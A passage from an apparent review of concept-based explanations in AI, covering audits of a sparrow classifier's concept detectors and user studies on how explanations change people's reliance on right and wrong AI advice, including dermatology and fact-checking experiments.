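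Data from another setting can expose a shortcut that every other test missed, if the shortcut fails there. An auditor of the ruler model would want photographs from a hospital that uses rulers for every mole or for none. The auditor needs to check the concepts as well as the label, because one can change without the other. Sinha and Zhang describe slight alterations to an image that remove a concept from the explanation or add a false one without changing the predicted label.

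### The sparrow model

Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model shows what the simplest kind of audit can reveal. The model distinguishes Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using six concepts, each shown to users as a box that lights up when the model detects that concept. It identified the correct species in 48 of 59 test images (81.4%). The paper's supplement gives each concept's precision and recall on the same images, and the counts below follow from those figures.

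| Concept in training | Name shown to users | Images annotated with it | Boxes lit | Right when lit | Right when unlit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid belly | plain sides | 29 | 14 | 13 (93%) | 29 of 45 |
| White throat | white throat | 30 | 28 | 23 (82%) | 24 of 31 |
| Buff breast | warm-coloured chest | 29 | 42 | 28 (67%) | 16 of 17 |
| Striped breast | striped chest | 30 | 54 | 29 (54%) | 4 of 5 |
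| Brown crown | crested head | 30 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 20 of 41 |
| Buff nape | warm-coloured eyebrow | 29 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 6 of 18 |

Brown crown has a precision of 50%, but 30 of the 59 images (51%) carry that annotation, as do 21 of the 41 images where its box is unlit. A user therefore learns almost nothing from whether the box is lit. The buff nape box is right less than half the time, whether lit or unlit, although with so few images this could be chance. Striped breast has a recall of 97%, but only because its box lights up for nearly every bird.

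Across all six concepts, 62% of the boxes were right. The label can be right more often because the predictor combines all six concept scores. In the images used to train it, each concept is present in every bird of one species and absent in every bird of the other. The fitting procedure therefore gives all the concepts equal weight, so several good scores can outweigh a bad one. The predictor also uses the strength of each score, which the boxes do not show.

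The same annotations limit the audit because they come from the species lists. All 30 Savannah sparrows are labeled as having a striped breast, a white throat and a brown crown, and all 29 Le Conte's sparrows are labeled as having the other three concepts. On these images, "has a striped breast" and "is a Savannah sparrow" are the same label, so a perfect stripe detector and a perfect species detector would get identical scores. Solid belly's 93% could therefore come from a detector that responds to plain bellies or to something else about Le Conte's sparrows. The predicted species matches the brown-crown annotation in 81% of images, while the brown-crown box matches it in only 49%.

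Bogani and colleagues trained the concept detectors on the other 198 species, so the detectors cannot have learned to recognise these two. They could still respond to a general resemblance to other sparrows with similar lists. Testing which explanation is right would require images for which the two predict different results, such as a Savannah sparrow photographed from behind, with new labels for what is visible. Those labels might also show that some apparent mistakes are correct, since the present audit marks a detector wrong for correctly reporting no visible stripes on such a bird.

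The renaming causes a separate problem. The study's instructions define "crested head" as a small tuft or raised group of feathers, but the detector learned from labels for a brown crown, which describe colour. "Warm-coloured eyebrow" likewise replaced a label for the back of the neck. The table's figures measure how well these detectors match the old names, and can't be used to infer how well they match the new ones.

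For the user study, Bogani and colleagues chose 20 photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible and checked the concepts by hand, using the displayed definitions. Each photograph had between zero and two wrong boxes, compared with an average of 2.3 in the audit of 59 images. The participants' results, which come later, are therefore based on explanations with fewer errors than the model would normally produce.

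### From precision to justified confidence

Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that a lit box justifies. Let π be the share of similar cases that have the concept, r the detector's recall, and φ its false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without the concept in which the box lights up anyway. Then

P(present | lit) = rπ / (rπ + φ(1 − π)).

A concept's precision is the share of its lit boxes that are right. A user's confidence in a displayed concept should therefore equal its audited precision on similar cases. For an unlit box, the corresponding figure is the share of unlit boxes that are right.

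The formula uses neither the label's accuracy nor the model's own score, which can look like a probability without being one. In the sparrow model, the score is a compressed measure of how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "present" and "absent". In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found that 99.7% of the variation in concept scores came from the lengths of the internal vectors and only 0.3% from how well their directions matched. Images with longer vectors tended to have extreme values for many concepts at once. A score of 0.9 justifies 90% confidence only if an audit shows that boxes with that score are right 90% of the time.

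The same formula can express how much a lit box should change someone's mind:

odds after seeing the box = odds before × r/φ.

For brown crown, r/φ is 0.30/0.31, or about 1, so the odds don't change. For solid belly, it is about 13. This form also shows why the audited cases have to be similar to the new one. Solid belly's 93% applies when about half of the birds have one. If only one bird in ten did and the detector worked as before, the odds would rise from 1:9 to about 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. An auditor comparing two hospitals should therefore look at recall and false alarms separately, because precision can differ between them even if the detector works equally well at both.

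High precision justifies confidence that the concept is present, but the score may still measure something else, as in the ruler case. To be confident in the stated reason, a user also needs evidence from edited images that the score depends on the border, and evidence from interventions that the diagnosis depends on the score.

### How many checks are enough

Solid belly's 93% rests on 14 lit boxes. With so few, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%.

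A detector can pass every check and still make errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Thirty faultless checks are still compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. An auditor who wants the same assurance for all 112 bird concepts at once has to allow for some of them passing by luck, which raises the limit from about 3/n to about 7.7/n.

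For precision, n is the number of lit boxes, which is small for rare concepts. The detector for attachment requests in Bogani and colleagues' other model lit up for about 7 of 1,000 emails. At that rate, collecting 300 lit boxes would take more than 40,000 emails. The cases must also be a random sample of the cases the user will face.

### Confidence without an audit

If nobody has audited a concept, r/φ is unknown. In the sparrow model it ranged from 0.7 to 13 across six detectors built by the same method from the same data, and nothing on the screen showed users each detector's value. Without an audit, the justified confidence is what the user would have without the box, based on how common the concept is in similar cases and what she can see for herself. The box can still suggest where to look. If she looks and finds a striped chest, her own observation gives her good reason to believe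 the stripes are there.

A correct prediction can be very weak evidence for the reasons given with it. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that her system's border score is sound or that it tracks rulers. She expects the system to diagnose 90% of cases correctly if the score is sound and 85% if it tracks rulers. One correct diagnosis multiplies the odds of a sound score by 0.90/0.85, which raises its probability from 50% to just over 51%. A wrong diagnosis would lower it to 40%. With a perfect reasoning shortcut, both accuracies are the same, so no number of correct predictions would make a sound score more likely.

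Correct predictions become informative when the two possibilities lead to different answers. If the doctor moves to a hospital with a ruler beside every mole, a system with a sound score might still be right 85% of the time, while one that tracks rulers might fall to 50%. Each correct diagnosis would then multiply the odds that the score is sound by 1.7, and ten in a row would raise the probability from 50% to over 99%.

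## How explanations change people's reliance on AI advice

Users who have no audit to consult must decide whether to follow the system's advice based on what they see on the screen. To find out whether an explanation helps them tell right advice from wrong or only makes them follow advice more often, experimenters need to record responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs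 and on the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The last column of the table is the rate at which people followed right advice minus the rate at which they followed wrong advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 12 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 8 |
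| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 12 |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 13 |

### How deference raises accuracy

The question has only two answers, so anyone who overrides wrong advice is right. If a is the share of advice that is right, F the rate at which people follow right advice and O the rate at which they override wrong advice, then

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × O.

For the first group this gives an overall accuracy of 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%, and for the last group 66.9%. The last group scored five points higher mostly because people agreed with the AI more, not because they judged its advice better. They also followed wrong advice more often, in about 65% of cases instead of 56%, and the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice barely changed. A participant who ignored the cars and accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, higher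 than any group's average.

Whether more agreement helps depends on a. Between the first group and the last, F rose by 9.6 points and O fell by 8.4, so accuracy rises only when 9.6a is greater than 8.4(1 − a), or when the advice is right more than about 47% of the time. If it were right 40% of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%. In the simplest case, an explanation makes people d points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by (2a − 1)d, which is positive when the advice is right more than half the time.

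This assumes people would not notice that a system was less accurate and adjust their reliance on it. Participants in the experiment received no feedback, so they had little chance to notice. A system that is right 90% of the time overall can also fall below the threshold on cases where a shortcut fails, such as smooth moles photographed with a ruler.

The comparison between the first and last groups combines two changes to the display. Averaged over both versions of the verdict, explanations raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. A direct test found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on responses to right and wrong advice, so these results don't establish that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The separate verdicts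 did make people worse at catching errors, lowering the rate of overriding wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

That harm came from the listings on which the two separate verdicts agreed, where showing those verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them had almost no effect when they disagreed. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that it was correct. Both separate verdicts came from the same AI model and could share its mistakes. A concept explanation can give a similar impression of independent support. If five concept scores in a bird model all respond to the species, they look like five separate observations confirming the label but provide only one piece of evidence for it.

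### Persuasion without useful content

Psychologists had found that people comply with a request more readily when it comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether this also holds for software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The researchers found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones, but thirty people in three groups are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. They also measured reported trust, not what people did with the advice.

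Wrong explanations can raise trust too. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system whose answers they could hardly judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. But the effect is not universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. Participants tended to follow their own intuitions, and people may be harder to persuade about pop songs than about things on which they have no opinion.

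In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied reliance using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so accepting all of the AI's advice offered no advantage. Adding explanations did not lead to more accurate decisions than showing the AI's predictions alone. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

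A more recent experiment shows the same pattern with a language model. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants received advice from GPT-4 that was correct 80% of the time, sometimes with written reasons or with the relevant words highlighted. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, the trained tutors followed it 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. With written reasons, these rates rose to 75% and 80%. The reasons also made people less likely to reject correct advice, and accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting had no significant effect on overreliance.

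The AI did not cause all of that overreliance. Without any advice, people made the same mistakes on more than half of the items that GPT-4 got wrong, so those items were probably hard for everyone. People spent 6 to 7 seconds on an item when they saw only the AI's answer and 10 to 13 seconds when it came with an explanation, but that was apparently too little time to find the flaws in wrong explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people similarly believed long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

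Explanations may also have opposite effects within one experiment. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with AI advice. Showing them which features mattered had the direct effect of reducing harmful use of the advice. But it also increased their trust in the AI's competence and led them to assign it more of the responsibility, both of which made harmful use more common.

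### The average effect

A meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It expresses effects in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, where participants' scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, an effect of 0.09 would be about one point of accuracy.

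Even that may be too high, because the estimated benefit over advice alone was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag compared important features, similar examples and hypothetical changes to the input, and had no separate category for concept explanations.

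The meta-analysis covers accuracy, not reliance, so even a clear benefit would not show that people had become better at spotting errors. A small average effect could also mean that explanations helped in some experiments and did harm in others. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They classified the effect of the interventions, which included explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and not explicit in six. Because the results are mixed, it is important to know when explanations help.

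### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have no reason to check. An explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance, even without an interface that forces people to think first.

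They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and people relied on wrong advice as much as they did with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising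 the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but the explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers designed them so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. But an AI system that misjudges a car's price can give reasons that are all true, so a buyer who checks them will find nothing wrong.

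Fact-checking is closer to ordinary use. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and its stated certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research, and they could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also received written reasons for the verdict, and others received an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain.

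| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Sources of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The gap between correct and wrong verdicts, 37 to 39 points, is about three times as large as in the used-car experiment. The documents probably helped, since people said they used them more than any other information. However, every group had them, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. The two tasks also differ in other ways. For example, asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

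Fewer people read all the evidence when they had written explanations. They did not rely on wrong verdicts measurably more often, perhaps because reading one document was often enough. Warren and colleagues also report that some participants noticed errors by comparing an explanation with the documents.

### Testing the account

If explanations reduce overreliance by making answers easier to verify, their effect on wrong advice should depend on what people can check with them.

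| Explanation | What it made easier to check | Effect on reliance on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path, large maze | whether the path crosses a wall | less |
| Written path, large maze | very little, because tracing it is tedious | no clear change |
| Reasons for a car's price verdict | little about the car's actual value | no clear change |
| Reasons for a verdict on praise | little beyond the short text itself | more |
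| Reasons for a fact-checking verdict | little beyond the documents everyone had | no clear change |

Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. A reader can detect a contradiction without knowing the right answer. Mishra and colleagues also cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

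In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by directing people to one hypothesis about a long text. On tedious tasks, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Nobody saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers.

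It also shows why the 47% threshold does not apply to every task. The model was right less than 47% of the time, but its advice still helped because people did even worse alone. Many of the questions also had more than two possible answers, so people who rejected a wrong suggestion could still answer incorrectly.

This account is hard to refute. Tracing a highlighted path should also be easier than solving a medium-sized maze, yet the explanation did not clearly reduce overreliance there. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the maze was too easy for the saved effort to matter. That is plausible, but any failure to reduce overreliance could be explained the same way. Comparisons between experiments have a similar problem, because it is easy to decide after an explanation succeeds that it made checking easy. The best evidence comes from the large mazes, where the researchers changed the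 difficulty of checking and kept the task the same. A stronger test would measure how long people take to check each explanation, use those times to predict the effect on reliance, and then run the experiment on several realistic tasks.

### Why checking a concept may not check the answer

When an AI explains its choice of maze exit by highlighting a path, the path also proves the choice correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The user can therefore verify the answer even if the explanation is completely unfaithful to how the AI found it.

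The presence of a concept named in an explanation rarely proves that the system's label is right. When the doctor in the ruler case sees that the border is ragged, she has confirmed one sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have ragged borders too, so she still relies on the system to judge how much the sign matters. She could see by looking if the system had labelled a smooth border "irregular", but not whether a ruler had affected the score of a ragged one.

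Suppose the screen shows "irregular border: present" for any score above 0.5, but the label predictor diagnoses melanoma only above 0.8. A slightly ragged border alone would score 0.6, giving a diagnosis of "benign". A ruler in the photograph raises the score to 0.9, which changes the diagnosis to "melanoma". The doctor checks the border, sees that it is ragged and accepts the diagnosis. She is right about the border, but she would have found the same thing without the ruler, when the system would have diagnosed "benign".

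This failure does not occur in a CBM whose label predictor receives only yes-or-no values, provided the user checks all of them. If every value is correct, the predictor gives the label it would give for the true concepts, however the encoder arrived at those values. The user then only has to judge whether the predictor's rule is sound. In practice, she may have to check 112 concepts, including those marked "absent" and some that are not visible in the photograph.

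Explanations produced after training and reasons written by a chatbot lack even this safeguard, because the answer does not have to depend on the concepts they name. In the nursing example, an employer could confirm that the chosen candidate had the skills GPT-3.5 mentioned and never discover that the model had based its choice on gender.

Successful checks might also discourage later ones. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). These correlations do not show causation. But if confirming a concept builds trust, a doctor who has found a ragged border every time the system reported an "irregular border" for months may stop checking. If she then moves to a hospital where every mole is photographed beside a ruler, she will miss the smooth borders that could have revealed the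 fault.

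## What people do when shown concept explanations

Many user studies of concept explanations only test whether people can understand the concepts. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), for example, 72 people picked out images that belonged to a concept, found the image that didn't belong in a set, and named the concept in one or two words. A ruler detector would do well on such a test, because anyone can see what its images have in common. But the test doesn't measure how people use a concept to make decisions.

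To measure the effect of concept explanations, experimenters need to compare people who see the concepts with people who see only the system's answer. Bogani and colleagues made this comparison with 705 people, far more than in the earlier experiments they discuss. In one of those, Das and colleagues found that concept explanations helped people improve at two simple games, but each group had only 15 players, and the researchers measured how well they played afterwards without the AI.

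### Emails and sparrows

In the first of two studies by Bogani and colleagues, 363 people did the familiar task of judging whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, though concepts such as "operational tone" were partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. This task was unfamiliar, but concepts such as "striped chest" were easier to judge by eye.

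Each person had one of four levels of support: no AI, the CBM's label, the label with six boxes showing which concepts the model had detected, or the label with boxes people could click to change a concept and update the label. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The CBM labeled eight of them correctly.

| Support | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, CBM right | Sparrows, CBM wrong |
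|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed boxes | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and clickable boxes | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Of the figures in the last column, Bogani and colleagues report only the 60%. The others are calculated from the previous two columns, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

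In both studies, people shown concepts were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label.

When the CBM mislabelled an email, people who saw fixed boxes were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The concepts helped them catch errors, but only raised their accuracy to about that of people with no AI. The evidence is weak, because the whole study had only six mislabelled emails and the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. People with clickable boxes did not do significantly better on these emails than people who saw only the label.

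The sparrow concepts brought no such gain. People who saw fixed boxes followed both right and wrong labels about five percentage points more often than the label-only group. They deferred more without getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and this raised their accuracy because the CBM was right on 80% of the photographs. People with clickable boxes followed fewer wrong labels, but none of the differences between groups on mislabelled photographs was statistically significant.

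Even the gain over unaided people may have little to do with explaining the CBM's answers. Everyone in the sparrow study saw example photographs of both species, but only the concept groups received a list of the six features, with definitions and the species each one indicated. Someone who learned from the list that Savannah sparrows have striped chests could use that regardless of what the boxes showed. A group with the list but no boxes would have separated the effect of the list from that of the boxes. The unaided group is also an unreliable baseline, because Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the study for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were in that group.

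### Correcting the concepts

The instructions asked people with clickable boxes to change any concept they disagreed with, but about a third never changed one (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Counting everyone who could click, people changed wrong boxes more often than right ones (22% against 9% in the email study and 33% against 5% in the sparrow study). They still left most errors uncorrected, even in photographs that Bogani and colleagues had chosen because every feature was visible.

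People identified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they changed at least one box and 79% when they changed none. For the emails, the rates were about the same (82% and 83%). Members of the clickable group who clicked at least once identified 86% of the sparrows correctly, significantly more than the label-only group's 79%. But people who click may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, since excluding non-clickers from the email study brought no comparable improvement. Still, excluding them raised the clickable group's odds of a right answer, relative to people with no AI, from 1.65 to 2.04 for the emails, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 for the sparrows. To rule out self-selection, an experimenter would have to require a random half of the participants to review every box.

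*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies in which people changed concepts with sliders. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a CBM that suggested moves based on pictures of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand. One version suggested the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, which was trained on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players made the move that a strategy guide recommends.

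| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, never used the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used the sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Groups that also had heat maps scored between 83% and 87%. In a first game without any AI, players had averaged 74.4%.

Concepts without sliders made players more accurate and more likely to agree with the model. More agreement is desirable with the accurate model, since a player who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 99%. But each of the eight groups had only 13 people, and the p-values (0.042 for accuracy and 0.036 for agreement) come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above 0.05.

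The sliders had no significant effect on accuracy. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, on 60 moves in total. Furby and colleagues report that players agreed with the model on 86.7% of those moves, compared with 77.1% of moves made without using a slider, and take this as a sign of greater trust. However, they counted a move as agreement if it matched any suggestion the model made before, during or after the slider changes, so using the sliders gave players more chances to match. Players agreed with the model's original suggestion at about the same rate whether they used the sliders (76.7%) or not (77.1%).

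Players did respond to errors they could see. When the model misread a card, players kept making about two changes per move throughout the session, but they changed correct concepts less often as they got used to the system.

In the second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They used a CBM with 22 concepts, and the model was right on 70% of the photographs. In the 88 cases where a doctor changed no concept, the doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. In the other 32, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which is closer to its accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who did not intervene trusted the model too much and that interventions helped them calibrate their trust.

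The doctors may instead have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy is also poor evidence of calibrated trust. Suppose a model is right on seven photographs out of ten. A doctor who agrees with it on four of those seven and on all three of its mistakes has agreed 70% of the time, but got only four photographs right. In the study, doctors who used the sliders were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%).

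The doctors were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the original diagnoses 77.5% of the time. If every answer was one of the two conditions, these figures imply that they followed about 90% of the right diagnoses and about half of the wrong ones. There was no group without concepts, so the results don't show whether the concepts made it easier or harder to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

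The doctors' changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate, and only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, correcting two knee concepts cut the error by about a quarter. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model rely on different concepts, but a label predictor that depends on the exact values of its scores, as in the cat and dog example, could produce the same result. Corrections seem to work better when users are the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues cite an experiment in which people improved their recommendations by 20% to 47% by editing the concepts in their own reading profiles.

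### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) studied a larger group of doctors. Their system looks for signs that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. Each explanation named the signs, outlined their locations, and described the evidence for them as strong or weak.

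Clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, classified the same lesions as melanomas or nevi (moles) in three phases at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first phase, with the system's diagnosis in the second, and with its diagnosis and explanation in the third. The results for the last two phases come from 116 people, 109 of whom had also completed the first. Without AI, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of nevi that a person identifies correctly) was 66.2%. The table compares the other two phases. The average ratings combine Chanda and colleagues' figures for cases in which the system was certain and cases in which it was uncertain.

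| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's decision (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six points, and the explanations added less than one, which could easily be chance. Agreement with the diagnoses rose significantly overall. The rise for wrong diagnoses was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a sizeable increase in overreliance is still possible.

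Confidence and trust both rose when the clinicians received explanations, though confidence had already risen when they first received AI support. Chanda and colleagues report the increases with explanations as 12% for confidence and 18% for trust, which sounds like much more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They probably averaged the percentage changes of individual ratings, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, although the average rating hasn't changed. Some of the increase may also come from familiarity, because everyone saw the explanations last, on lesions that nearly all of them had already judged twice.

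Trust depended far more on whether the clinicians agreed with the diagnosis. Their average trust rating was 7.6 when they agreed with the system and 4.8 when they disagreed. Trust was practically identical whether or not the system reported strong evidence.

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the system more when it gave the reasons they would have given. In the first phase, the clinicians had chosen signs from the same list to explain their diagnoses. The overlap between two explanations is twice the number of shared signs, divided by the sum of the signs in each. If a clinician names two signs and the system three, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians (0.28), so experts evidently give quite different reasons for diagnosing the same lesion.

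When clinician and system made the same diagnosis, the clinician's trust hardly rose with the overlap between their reasons (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. The system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. The system learned this from one annotator, who chose that reason for most of the nevi, and many of the clinicians disagreed with it. Clinicians may therefore trust familiar reasons somewhat more, but the relationship is weak even for melanomas.

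A familiar reason also may not be the real one. The researchers checked for one kind of shortcut by measuring which parts of the image the system relied on. Heat maps for their system were about 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with about four times for an ordinary network. This is some evidence that the system wasn't relying on rulers, which usually lie outside the lesion, but it doesn't rule out misleading cues inside the lesion.

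*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found a small gain in accuracy with explanations. In this eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions with AI support, then diagnosed them again at least two weeks later with the AI's explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Each lesion counts for 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half a lesion per person.

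The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found an effect and the earlier one did not. The system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence. But the order was fixed again, and no group saw the plain diagnoses twice, so some of the gain could come from practice. The gain was not significant among the 25 dermatologists who wore an eye-tracking device instead of using a webcam.

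The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, experienced users of dermoscopy, the close-up imaging method used in both studies, gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used it lost accuracy. In the 2025 study, years of experience made no difference.

The 2024 system derived its diagnosis from the signs, so a clinician who confirmed two signs of melanoma had confirmed that its rule applied. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the newer system a separate output for the diagnosis, which it computes alongside the signs. It could therefore identify every sign correctly and still base its diagnosis on something else. Participants saw similar explanations in both studies and could not have told from the screen which system they were using.

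### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

If users know that a system might be relying on something irrelevant, a concept explanation might help them check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with models they had deliberately spoiled by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They called a model spurious if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

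Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw its predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a list of influential training images, or concept scores from TCAV. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

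No explanation helped the people who had not been warned. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only with visible signals such as the tag. This favours concept explanations over heat maps, which were tested under the same conditions. But TCAV can only score concepts that an analyst thinks of and collects examples for, so somebody has to suspect the tag before TCAV can reveal it.

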